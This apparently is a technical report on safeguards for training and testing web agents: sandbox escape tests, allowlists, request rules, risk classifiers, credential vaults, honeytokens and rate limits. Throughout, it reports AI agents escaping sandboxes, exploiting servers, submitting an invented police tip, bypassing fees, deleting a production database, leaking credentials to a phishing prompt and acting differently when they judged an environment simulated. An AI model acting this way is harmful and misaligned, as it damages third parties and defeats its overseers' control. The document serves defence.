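A fixed list of tests covers only the gaps its author thought of. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to have the model look for others before an evaluation begins. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test takes place without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, so that a successful escape leads only into another closed environment. Evaluators should test at length because the evaluation that follows may involve thousands of runs.

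This helps, but it doesn't prove that a sandbox is secure. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before agents escaped from it. ExploitGym ran tens of thousands of agents, many of which shared what they found, and a supervised test can hardly match that effort. In RL, a developer should also keep escape tests out of the scored tasks, since rewarding a model for escaping would teach it to try.

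Evaluators should also confirm that every task has a solution. In Anthropic's incidents, the research model turned to real systems after it could not reach its intended target, and Opus 4.7 did so after having difficulty reaching its own. OpenAI's figures show the same pattern on a larger scale. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be solvable but very hard, so removing them all would deprive an evaluation of some of its most informative tasks.

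Closing the network boundary can make a web agent's task impossible. In the spreadsheet task in May, the network restriction worked, but the task depended on files outside the boundary. The most direct safeguard is to run a known solution to each task through the same proxy and allowlist that the agents will use. An agent's earlier success is weaker evidence that a task can be solved, because the agent may have cheated. Live websites also change, so a task that was solvable last week may not be today. OpenAI acknowledges that, at the scale of its training runs, it is difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended.

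### Instructions and independent layers

Anthropic advises phrasing limits as instructions, which matters most when the boundary has failed. If the connection turns out to be open, an instruction to stay off the internet still applies, but a claim that there is no connection is false. Anthropic also asks evaluators to state in every prompt which targets and actions are permitted and what the network limits are.

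Some evidence suggests that better prompts would reduce the harm. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the harness and system prompt that ChatGPT uses in production. Because both changed together, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the prompt.

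Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since added explicit limits in prompts, a process for verifying sandboxes, stronger isolation for high-risk tests and a classifier that can block actions in real time. OpenAI now puts two network barriers around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster of machines. It is also adding controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits.

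Extra layers add much less protection if they can fail for the same reason. Two barriers that each fail in one run in 1,000 will fail together in only one run in a million if their failures are independent, but if both load their rules from the same faulty file, they fail together in one run in 1,000 and the second adds nothing. A monitor can have a similar weakness if it relies on the model's claims about its environment, which a rule at the network gateway does not. Anthropic found that one set of monitors, which read the model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that its environment was simulated.

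Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents grow more capable. The Hugging Face attack supports this view, since the agents defeated controls that OpenAI had tested. The view is less persuasive as an argument against simple checks, because Anthropic would probably have prevented all seven of its runs by confirming, before starting each one, that a request to a test server was refused.

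### Re-certifying training environments

In RL, the network boundary is part of the environment, along with the task, tools and scoring. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It also discovered that misconfigurations had caused some runs to train on the model's written reasoning, which the company avoids because it could teach a model to hide its thinking.

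In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software and introduced a specification that every environment and reward must meet. Each environment's owners used the pause to test and repair it, and every repaired environment then had to pass certification.

This review flagged over 10 per cent of the production environments for problems that included broken tasks and misconfiguration as well as reward hacking, so the figure doesn't show how many had an open network boundary. Some flawed environments also got past the new process. In certain cases, the automated monitors flagged a real problem but human reviewers dismissed it as a false alarm, so the environment stayed in training longer than it should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

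The freeze did not cover evaluations. The earliest incident Anthropic disclosed in July happened in April, the month the freeze began, and the company says third-party evaluations were the main thing its security work overlooked that spring. After the disclosures, Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. OpenAI paused RL on the latest models it planned to release while it strengthened and tested its research environments. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, and the company reported significant costs and delays to its research.

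## Harmful actions on permitted websites

Once `www.shop.example` is on the allowlist, an agent can search the shop, open an account, post a review, upload a photograph, write to customer service and place an order. A developer who wants to allow only searches needs a second set of rules for what the agent may do on permitted sites.

### A permitted service that carried files out

Anthropic encountered this problem in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine and sends outgoing traffic through a proxy with an allowlist. The list had to include Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs to work but which also accepts file uploads. In January, Willison (2026) described an attack found by Prompt Armor, a security company. Hidden instructions in a document led Claude to upload the user's other files to an outsider's Anthropic account. The proxy forwarded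 the files because their destination was on the list.

Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a destination filter, because it allows access to every function the domain offers. The company then put a proxy inside the virtual machine to inspect all traffic to the interface. The proxy forwards only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so an upload with an outsider's credentials fails. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The check has to happen inside the machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

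Anthropic could write such a precise rule because it runs the service and knew which token to expect. Developers of web agents rarely know that much about other people's websites. Data could leak in a similar way through any permitted site with a comment box or an upload form.

### The October 2026 disclosure

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported unintended actions that Claude models had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Its earlier disclosures concerned exercises in which it had asked models to attack something, but these examples came from ordinary work, such as a scientific analysis and a statistics project. The table lists the report's four categories, with details from Bot Mutiny and from *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026).

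| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool hosted by a university, and exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server |
| Submitting a sensitive form on a real website | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police an invented tip about a homicide |
| Working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee | Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee |
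| Using URL shortening services to get round limits in the fetch tool | The operator of one such service contacted Anthropic |

Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it reached a page about an unsolved homicide on a Philadelphia police website, which included a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the site contained no description of a perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it more than two months later.

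Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in the report to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. The police tip doesn't fit this explanation, because nothing had blocked the model. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says its view may change. If that is right, training the model to stop at obstacles would not have prevented the tip, since the assignment encouraged the model to try things on unfamiliar pages.

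Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports a second case, in which a model submitted forms on an unnamed government website instead of stopping before submission. Some of the affected websites belonged to federal, state and local US agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

The company says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and, to its knowledge, involved no customer data. It considers them significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September. That seems a fair judgement of the consequences. In Philadelphia, however, none of Anthropic's safeguards stopped the false lead, which never reached detectives because it was marked as spam.

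How often Claude does such things is unknown. Rijo points out that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected, and that no independent party has verified the cases. In October, Anthropic had also not finished scanning the RL environments in which Claude has internet access, which are the most relevant to training. Meanwhile, it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

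### Rules for individual requests

A developer can write finer rules because browsers label each request with a method. GET requests a page, POST sends data for the website to process, and less common methods such as PUT and DELETE replace or remove content. Under web standards, a GET request should only retrieve information, but not every website follows this rule.

A proxy that decrypts traffic can check the method together with the path, which is the part of the address after the domain. A harness can also intercept requests inside the browser, before encryption. Web firewalls have long used rules of this kind. For the shop, they might be:

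- Allow GET requests, except to paths under `/account`, `/checkout` and `/unsubscribe`.
- Allow POST requests to `/search`.
- Refuse everything else.

Read-only access is a broader restriction that blocks every HTTP method meant to change something. Anthropic notes that an agent with read-only access to a database can be deployed far more broadly than one that can write to a live system. A database can enforce that limit itself, but public websites seldom offer a read-only mode, so the developer has to approximate one by allowing only GET requests. This fails wherever a site uses HTTP methods incorrectly.

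The developer can also hold state-changing actions until a person approves them, or divert a form to a dummy endpoint, a substitute address that accepts the data and returns a plausible confirmation page. The agent then practises filling in the form without sending anything to the real website. Software engineers routinely test programs against substitutes like this, but no AI developer appears to have publicly described using them to train agents on live websites.

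Three common features of websites are hard cases for these controls. Some search forms send their data by POST, as order and message forms do. Some links change data as soon as the browser opens them, for example by cancelling a subscription. A newsletter sign-up can send mail to a stranger if the agent enters that person's address. Even if the newsletter requires confirmation, the stranger receives one message requesting it.

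| Control | Search form that uses POST | Link that changes data when opened | Newsletter sign-up that uses POST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules by path and method | Allowed, if someone has added the search path | Allowed by mistake, unless someone has excluded the path | Refused |
| Read-only access | Refused by mistake | Allowed by mistake | Refused |
| Approval of every POST request | Held, so reviewers face a stream of harmless searches | Sent without review | Held, and a reviewer can refuse it |
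| Dummy endpoint | Unhelpful, because the agent needs real results | Works only if someone has identified the link | Works: the agent gets a confirmation and nobody gets mail |

All four controls fail to stop an agent from following the link unless someone has found it beforehand. A developer can look for such links while preparing a site, which is feasible for 50 domains but not for 100,000.

Some websites send searches, reviews and orders to the same path and distinguish them only in the request body. The proxy then has to read the body, and the developer has to learn its format. Other sites save a form's contents while the visitor is typing. A rule on outgoing requests would catch this, but a harness that checks only for a click on "Submit" would not.

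Approval is difficult at the scale of training. If the harness held one action in 1,000 in the hypothetical run with 1.44 million page actions an hour, reviewers would receive 1,440 requests an hour. At 30 seconds each, every hour of training would require 12 hours of review. Reviewers would probably also become less attentive, as users of Claude Code did. Approving each form once is more practical. A reviewer finds out what the shop's search form does and adds a rule, which the proxy applies to every rollout.

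For a run that covers many unfamiliar websites, the safest default is to refuse every POST request that nobody has approved. This would probably have stopped the police tip, but it would also disable some search boxes until somebody reviews them.

Request rules protect less well against the first category in Anthropic's report, because a request that exploits a software flaw can look like an ordinary page view. Limiting a task to the few paths it needs would prevent some of these attempts.

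### Predicting what a click will do

A classifier can judge an action by its likely effect, using the text on a button and the page around it. That makes it a useful addition to fixed rules, especially for links that change data under a harmless method. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, tested how well AI models make this judgement. Trained annotators explored 193 real websites and labelled 4,939 actions with one of three risk levels:

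- **Safe:** the action has only trivial effects that the user can undo at once, such as following a link, using the site's search bar or typing a review without posting it.
- **Low:** the effects are minor and reversible and concern only the user, such as adding an item to a cart or logging out.
- **High:** the effects are significant or irreversible, may reach other people, or carry legal, financial or ethical risks. Examples are posting a public review, sending an email and deleting an account.

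The annotators could revise a label after seeing an action's effect, but to avoid harm they carried out an action only when unsure of its risk. Many labels are therefore also informed predictions.

Without special training, leading models generally chose the right level for about 60 per cent of actions or fewer, and frontier models missed more than 40 per cent of the high-risk ones. Zheng and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,982 of the labelled actions. This raised its accuracy from 37 to 80 per cent and the share of high-risk actions it caught from 20 to 76 per cent. The table compares the trained model with OpenAI's o3, which had no special training for the task. Both worked from screenshots.

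| Test set | o3: accuracy | o3: high-risk actions caught | Trained model: accuracy | Trained model: high-risk actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New actions, mostly on familiar websites | 61% | 41% | 87% | 83% |
| New websites in familiar fields | 55% | 51% | 88% | 90% |
| Little-visited websites | 55% | 31% | 85% | 86% |
| New fields: social media and entertainment | 62% | 39% | 75% | 67% |

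The trained model did well on new websites of a familiar type, but missed a third of the high-risk actions in fields it had not seen. Developers should therefore test the classifier on any new kind of website before adding it to a run. The untrained models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so a current model would probably do better.

If one page action in 10,000 were high-risk, the hypothetical run would produce 144 such actions an hour. At a catch rate of 76 per cent, even the trained model would miss about 35 of them. Zheng and colleagues say that such guardrails need to catch nearly everything, and that theirs falls short.

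The classifiers also raised false alarms. They often rated a "Checkout" button as high-risk when it only opened the next page, and did the same with the intermediate steps of a passport application, which have no effect until the final submission. Blocking these steps in training would prevent the agent from practising safe actions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that better guardrails may need a world model, which predicts how an action will change a page.

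Their system was designed for an agent with a user present. When it flags an action, the user can approve it, reject it so that the agent looks for a safer alternative, or take over. An unattended training run has to handle most flags automatically, which usually means rejecting the action.

The risk levels also suit a single user better than a training run. Adding a shirt to a cart is low-risk because it affects only the person shopping. But some shops reserve items in a cart, so hundreds of parallel sessions could make the shirt appear sold out to real customers. A developer should therefore consider the combined effect of low-risk actions on each website, as well as the risk of each action.

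More recent work at Anthropic covers a wider range of behaviour. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic deployed a classifier that flags attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks each flagged action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said in October that new tooling had blocked all the cases in its report in tests. This is encouraging, but the developers already knew those cases. The result doesn't show how many new ones the tooling would miss or how many harmless actions it would block.

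### What website owners can ask for

Website owners usually know better than an AI developer which of their forms reach a person and which links change data. The robots.txt file, which dates from 1994, was designed for crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines. Owners can use it to list pages to avoid and to request a delay between requests, though some crawlers ignore the delay setting. They can't use it to let a visitor read a page but not press a button there.

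*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file called agent-permissions.json to fill this gap. The site's owner puts the file at a standard address on the site and can link to different rules from individual pages. The file must contain basic information about itself and rules for page elements. One example rule forbids agents to click any element the owner has marked "no-agent". Another requires a person's approval before an agent follows a link, and a third allows at most 10 clicks an hour on a "Post" button.

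The owner can also add guidelines in ordinary language. For instance, these can require agents to add "_bot" to the username of any account they create and forbid them from sending direct messages to anyone except administrators. A final part can point agents to an API that offers the same functions as the web pages.

A training developer could enforce much of such a file. The harness could read the rules before a session starts and block clicks on forbidden elements. If a rule requires a person's approval and nobody is available, the harness would have to refuse the action. Limits on clicks need to apply to the whole run, because 2,000 sessions that each posted 10 times an hour could leave 20,000 posts. The file's guidelines in ordinary language are harder to enforce because a model has to interpret them.

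A program can ignore both files or never read them, and Marro and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal depends on voluntary compliance. They argue that this can still work when both sides benefit. Major search engines have consistently followed robots.txt, while scrapers that want as much data as possible often ignore it. If well-behaved agents followed a site's rules, its owner could concentrate on blocking the others. The argument is plausible for shops and booking services, which gain from agents' visits, but weaker for websites that depend on advertising, as Marro and colleagues recognise. Even a shop has little reason to welcome agents during a training run, because they don't buy anything.

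Website owners can refuse requests at the server, but many such refusals depend on visitors identifying themselves honestly. In small, informal tests, Saxton's *The limits of Claude's web access* (2026) found that CNN's website returned an error to a request identified as Claude and a normal page to an ordinary request. Other sites challenged any visitor that did not appear to be a real browser. An agent in training often uses a real browser, so unless the developer labels its traffic, an owner who wants to turn it away may not be able to distinguish its visits from a person's.

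## Test-only credentials and secrets kept out of the agent's reach

An agent has to log in before it can practise tracking an order or changing a delivery address. The developer therefore has to supply accounts, passwords and keys, any of which could leak or be misused. The safest credentials are ones that can do no harm if that happens, and the developer should keep all others where the agent cannot read them.

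### What makes a credential test-only

A test-only credential is a password, key or account made for testing, whose loss or misuse harms no real person or system. To decide whether a credential qualifies, a developer can imagine that it has leaked, or that the agent has used it in the worst possible way, and ask whether that would affect any real person, account or sum of money.

| Credential | Worst use | Test-only? |
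|---|---|---|
| Payment key in test mode | Someone creates fake payments and refunds | Yes, if test mode shares nothing with the live account |
| Dummy account on the developer's own site | Someone wrecks the site, and the developer restores it | Yes, if the password works nowhere else |
| Dummy account on a real shop | Someone posts false reviews, writes to sellers or places orders that nobody will pay for | No |
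| "Test" key that also opens production systems | Someone deletes customers' data | No |

The payment company Stripe shows why the first answer is conditional. Stripe's *API keys* explains that every request runs either in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, or in live mode, which processes real payments. But Stripe also has an older test mode. *Testing use cases* warns that, in this mode, some settings changed in the dashboard, the website for managing the account, also change in the live account. A developer who still uses the older mode should therefore not give the agent a dashboard login.

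A dummy account on a real shop holds no real person's money or data, so a leak would do its owner little harm. But the agent can still affect the shop's staff, sellers and customers. The developer can reduce this risk by not adding a payment card to the account and by blocking reviews and messages at the proxy, or can ask the shop for an account on its test system.

In 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, discovered that one of its keys had far broader permissions than intended. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the company's head, Crane, said the key was created only to add and remove web domains at Railway, its hosting provider. It also allowed every other operation in Railway's programming interface, including deleting stored data, and Crane said Railway had given no warning of this. According to Crane's account in the AI Incident Database, a coding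 agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was then doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it met an obstacle and deleted the production database and its attached backups in nine seconds. The last usable backup was three months old.

Before a run, a developer can try to read production data with each test key and confirm that the attempt fails. The provider's list of the key's permissions is better evidence, because a key that cannot read data may still be able to delete it.

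### Where an exposed secret ends up

Some credentials, such as the key that gives the harness access to the model, can't be test-only. The simplest way to supply one is to put it in the prompt, a file or an environment variable (a setting that programs in the session can read). Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) object in *CapSeal* that the agent "can both use and reveal" a credential supplied this way, and anyone who holds the credential can use it.

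In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) trace how a key pasted into a prompt can spread into conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. Deleting the prompt does not remove those copies.

In RL, the model can also learn the secret. When an agent types a password during a successful rollout, the password is part of the model's output, so the update makes the model more likely to produce it again. Over thousands of rollouts with the same account, the model could memorise the password and repeat it to users after release. No AI developer appears to have reported this from web-agent training, but Kenney and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models reproduced secrets from their training data.

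Exposed credentials are common in agent software. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found that 155 could expose credentials through their configuration. Only 99 of those had visible measures for managing secrets or removing them from output. The study did not test whether the measures worked or whether anyone could exploit the exposures. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found keys in start-up files, project settings and configuration files open to every user of the machine.

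Moving a secret into secure storage doesn't help if software then copies it into the session. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code the agent writes can still read it there.

### Anthropic's phishing exercise

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested the company's defences by emailing an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it, and Anthropic reports that Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts with the same prompt.

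The result comes from one carefully written prompt, so it is not a general success rate for such attacks. On a prompt injection benchmark, in which attackers use hostile instructions to hijack a model, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on single attempts and 5 to 6 per cent of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. In the exercise, the instruction came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same. It concluded that only the environment could have prevented the leak, by blocking the outgoing message and keeping the credentials file out of reach.

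The exercise is relevant to training because a task prompt has much the same authority as a user's request. A language model wrote InSTA's 150,000 tasks, and probably nobody has read them all. A task that told the agent to paste a key into a web form might look like ordinary work. Screening would catch some of these tasks, but if the agent's session contains no keys, it can't leak one when screening misses a task.

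### How a vault supplies a secret

A secrets vault is a service that stores credentials and releases or applies them under set rules. For agents, having a proxy apply the secret is safer because the secret then never enters the session. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes such a system for connecting Claude to outside tools. A proxy receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the tool, so not even the harness handles the credential. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, in which the model and its container receive only placeholders and the egress proxy inserts the real values for approved domains.

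Both systems serve customers, and neither company appears to have published how it handles logins when it trains web agents. Adapted to a test account on the shop's website, the method could work like this:

1. An engineer stores the password in the vault, on a machine that the browser session cannot reach. A rule limits its use to POST requests to `/login` on `www.shop.example`.
2. When a session opens, the scheduler gives it a token that identifies it to the proxy and works nowhere else.
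3. The agent types a placeholder, `SHOP_PASSWORD`, into the login form. The model's output and the recorded rollout contain only this placeholder.
4. The proxy decrypts the request. It checks that the session is active, that the permission has not expired, that nobody has revoked it, and that the session has not used up its quota of logins. It then checks the method, domain and path.
5. If every check passes, the proxy fetches the password, substitutes it for the placeholder and sends the request to the shop over an encrypted connection.
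6. The proxy removes the password from the response if the shop has repeated it, and records the decision without the secret.

The checks come from Jin and colleagues' design, which handles calls to programming interfaces and remote commands. Web logins add a complication because the website sends back a session cookie, a piece of data that keeps the browser logged in. Anyone who copies the cookie can use the account until it expires. The proxy can keep the real cookie and give the browser a substitute, or the developer can withhold every tool that would let the agent read cookies.

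Binding the password to one domain protects it from imitation websites. If a deceptive page leads the agent to log in at `shop-login.example`, the proxy does not insert the password, and the page's owner receives at most the placeholder `SHOP_PASSWORD`.

A short lifetime limits the value of a leaked credential. Rollouts in the hypothetical run last about 66 seconds, so a session token could expire after five minutes. Replacing secrets on a schedule, called rotation, makes forgotten copies useless. With a vault, an engineer changes one record, and the sessions keep using the same placeholder. The Amazon Web Services guidance *Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* recommends rotating test credentials after each round of security testing and auditing the record of who used them.

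Revoking a credential cancels it immediately. Anthropic, for example, can revoke a Cowork machine's session token without affecting the user's login. In training, giving each session its own token would let a developer cut off one misbehaving session and leave the other 1,999 running.

Limiting what each token permits also helps, but Anthropic decided not to rely on it alone. A narrow token is safe only if the developer has correctly judged what the model could do with it, and that judgement can go out of date as models improve.

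### Sixteen probes of one vault

Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested whether code in a sandbox could use a credential without being able to find it. They ran the tests on 27 September 2026, using their company's own product, Corvic Security Vault. In one experiment, the code had permission to use a connection to FRED, an economic data service. In the other, it had a connection to GitHub, where programmers store and share code. The researchers set an expected result for each probe in advance.

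Some probes searched the sandbox for credentials. Others contacted unrelated websites to check whether the vault would attach the credential there too. One request to GitHub had to succeed, to confirm that the sandbox had a working connection.

All 16 probes gave the expected security result:

- GitHub accepted the request as authenticated, although the code held no credential.
- None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables contained a recognisable secret, and none of 12 common credential files existed.
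- Three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, returned no credential.
- Two addresses that can issue credentials to cloud machines did not respond within six seconds.

The connection to FRED failed because the vault sent the key in a request header, while FRED requires it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but in RL a fault like this would make the agent fail every task that needed the connection. A developer should test every login before training starts.

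Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that 16 hand-picked probes cannot yield a failure rate. They did not test redirects, browser tools or an approved website that had become malicious, all of which matter for web agents. They also used a fixed list of probes, whereas an agent under pressure to finish a task might search longer and in less obvious places. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that this vault could authenticate a request without leaving the secret in the usual places.

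The researchers also rated eight threats from 1 to 25 by likelihood and impact. They judged that the vault lowered the rating for secrets pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but the rating for connections with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. An agent that cannot read the shop's password can still cancel an order while logged in, so the developer also needs rules for individual requests.

### Credentials that agents find or create

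A vault protects only the secrets the developer puts in it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in one of the 2026 break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, the model found a password in a file on another organisation's machine, used it to gain administrator access and then collected more credentials. Anthropic had earlier seen Claude Mythos Preview search a computer's running processes for users' credentials.

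Agents can also create credentials. Claude Mythos 5 needed an account with the package registry to publish its malicious package. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, but registered with a disposable email address instead. Sometimes an agent acts without a credential, as in the unpaid database query that Anthropic disclosed in October.

Developers can give the agent fewer chances to find credentials by scanning machine images and task files before a run and starting every session from a clean image. They can also set the proxy to refuse any credential it did not attach itself. Jin and colleagues' broker rejects authorisation headers supplied by the agent, and Anthropic's fix to Cowork applied a similar rule to one service. On the shop's website, the proxy could refuse any login form without an approved placeholder and block the registration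 and password-reset pages.

These rules work best on familiar websites. A password in an ordinary form field looks like any other text, and nobody can list every login page on 100,000 sites. Blocking email services would stop registration on the many websites that send a confirmation link, but not on the rest. If one rollout in 1,000 in the hypothetical run opened an account, the agents would create about 109 accounts an hour on other people's websites. A developer who wants an agent to learn registration should use copies of websites for those tasks.

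### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or honeytoken, is a fake password or key planted where an intruder or misbehaving agent might find it. *PHANTOM* (2026) explains that a decoy makes a good alarm because it has no legitimate purpose, so any use of it is a violation. In a training run, the decoy could be a key to a server that the developer owns. An attempt to use it would alert the developer without reaching anyone else's systems.

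Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for the chance of catching an agent that picks one credential at random:

chance of detection = k ÷ (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here *k* is the number of decoys, *m* is the number of real credentials the agent can see, and *β* is the chance that the monitor misses a decoy that the agent reveals. With one real key, four decoys and a 5 per cent miss rate, the chance is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 per cent. If a vault holds the real key, *m* is zero and the chance rises to 95 per cent, so decoys work better alongside a vault than in place of one.

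The formula fails if the agent can distinguish decoys from real keys. *PHANTOM* gives the example of a payments company whose real keys carry role names that match its services, while a generic decoy might belong to a user called "admin". Chauhan and Revankar call their results preliminary, and they tested decoys on only a small set of scenarios. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence of good behaviour, because the agent may never have come across the decoy.

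Anthropic used a related alarm after its phishing exercise. Employees had shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat service, and then realised that some of Anthropic's agents read messages there. They added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text, so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Agents that recognise test accounts

One objection to test-only credentials is that an agent may recognise them. An account called `testuser17` with no past orders doesn't look like a customer's. If the agent decides that nothing is at stake, it may buy or delete things more freely than it would in a real account, and training could reinforce the habit.

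The evidence that models behave differently in simulations comes from cybersecurity exercises, such as the replica in which newer Claude models did harm only after saying the environment was simulated. But during the original incident, when Mythos 5 saw signs that it was on the real internet, it noted several times that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. No published study appears to compare how web agents treat dummy and real accounts.

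Developers can make test accounts more convincing with plausible names and order histories, and keep the "test" label in the vault's records, where the agent can't read it. AWS likewise advises that test environments resemble production closely enough to give valid findings. A real customer's account would be a poor substitute because it would expose that person to every mistake made in training, whereas a test-only credential protects outsiders whether or not the agent believes it is real. Developers should penalise needless purchases and deletions in dummy accounts as if they were real, and treat good behaviour there as only weak evidence of how the agent will treat customers' accounts.

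## Rate limits and caps on parallel sessions

Even agents that only search can harm a website if enough of them search at once. The hypothetical run's 2,000 sessions, each loading a page every 5 seconds, would load 400 pages a second. If a fifth of the sessions were on the shop's website, it would have to serve 80 pages a second, instead of the 8 it would serve if traffic were spread evenly. Each page also triggers requests for images, scripts and data, so at an assumed 30 requests a page, those sessions would send 2,400 requests a second to the shop and the companies that host its files.

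A developer can limit this traffic in three ways. A rate limit restricts the number of requests in a given period, a concurrency cap restricts the number of sessions open at once, and a budget restricts the total for a whole run.

| Ceiling | Example for the shop | What it protects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | 1 page load a second | The server's capacity from moment to moment | Slow requests that pile up, and small effects that add up over weeks |
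| Concurrency cap | 5 sessions | Open connections and stock reserved in carts; the developer's hardware | A few sessions that act very fast |
| Budget | 20,000 page loads a run | The owner's bandwidth bill | A run that spends its whole budget in minutes |

A limit of one page load per second still allows 86,400 a day, or about 2.6 million in 30 days, so a long run also needs a cap on total page loads.

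### The token bucket

Network engineers commonly enforce rate limits with the token bucket algorithm. The proxy keeps a counter, the bucket, which starts with *b* tokens. It gains *r* tokens a second but never holds more than *b*. The proxy removes one token for each request it lets through, and holds requests back while the bucket is empty.

At the start of any period of *t* seconds, the bucket holds at most *b* tokens, and it gains at most *rt* more during the period. Therefore:

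requests in *t* seconds ≤ *b* + *rt*

With a burst of 10 and a rate of 1 request a second, the sessions can send at most 10 + 60 = 70 requests in a minute. Over an hour, the maximum is 3,610, so the burst barely affects the long-run average. The burst lets an agent click through a few pages without waiting each time.

A counter that resets every minute gives a weaker guarantee. With a limit of 60 requests a minute, sessions could send 60 just before the reset and 60 just after it, for a total of 120 within two seconds. The token bucket above would allow at most 12 in the same time.

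The developer also has to decide what uses up a token. The harness can easily count page loads, but the proxy's count of individual requests is closer to the load on the website. Some requests also put far more load on the server than others. Crossref's *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026) announced separate limits for different types of request to its database of scholarly publications. A developer could similarly deduct one token for an ordinary page and ten for a complex search.

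### One counter for each website

The bound holds only if all sessions share one bucket. If the 2,000 sessions run on 100 machines and each machine keeps its own bucket for the shop, every machine stays within 70 requests a minute, but together they can send 7,000. An engineer who adds machines to speed up training also raises the limit, probably without noticing.

The counter therefore belongs at the egress proxy, or in a small database that all the proxies query. The check takes very little time. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) tested a filter for agents on personal computers with 14 cases that included rate limiting, and the filter averaged about 0.2 milliseconds per decision. A shared counter adds a trip across the network, which is still short compared with the 5 seconds between actions. If the counter fails, the proxy should hold requests until the counter works again.

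Each website needs its own bucket, because a single limit of 50 requests a second across 50 sites would allow all 50 requests to go to the shop. Separate buckets for each host name can be too narrow, however. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, applies its API limits across all its sites, so Wikipedia and its sister projects should share one bucket. Other runs at the same company should share it too, because several teams may collect the same data, as Wikimedia pointed out in slides for the IETF, an internet standards body.

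Published training systems limit the total number of browsers but do not appear to set a limit for each website. Yang and colleagues capped their run at 80 to 100 browsers. Bai and colleagues ran 256 and built a queue to avoid flooding the server that ran the browsers, rather than the websites they visited, with requests.

### How many sessions a limit can support

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives the number of sessions that a rate limit can keep busy:

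*L* = *λW*

Here *λ* is the number of page loads per second, *W* is the time from one session's page load to its next, and *L* is the average number of active sessions. At 1 page load per second and one action every 5 seconds per session, *L* = 1 × 5 = 5. A sixth session would not increase the total rate of page loads and would only make the others wait.

With the same limit on all 50 sites, the run can use 250 sessions instead of 2,000, and would complete about 13,600 rollouts an hour instead of 109,000. That would still suit a small project. Yang and colleagues collected about 54,000 rollouts in training, which would take roughly four hours of browsing at this pace.

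A rate limit without a matching cap on parallel sessions wastes hardware. If 400 sessions shared the shop's allowance, each could act only once every 400 seconds, and a rollout of average length would take 88 minutes. Yang and colleagues gave each browser one processor and stopped any rollout after 10 minutes. With those settings, the 400 sessions would occupy 400 processors, and nearly all would time out after one or two actions.

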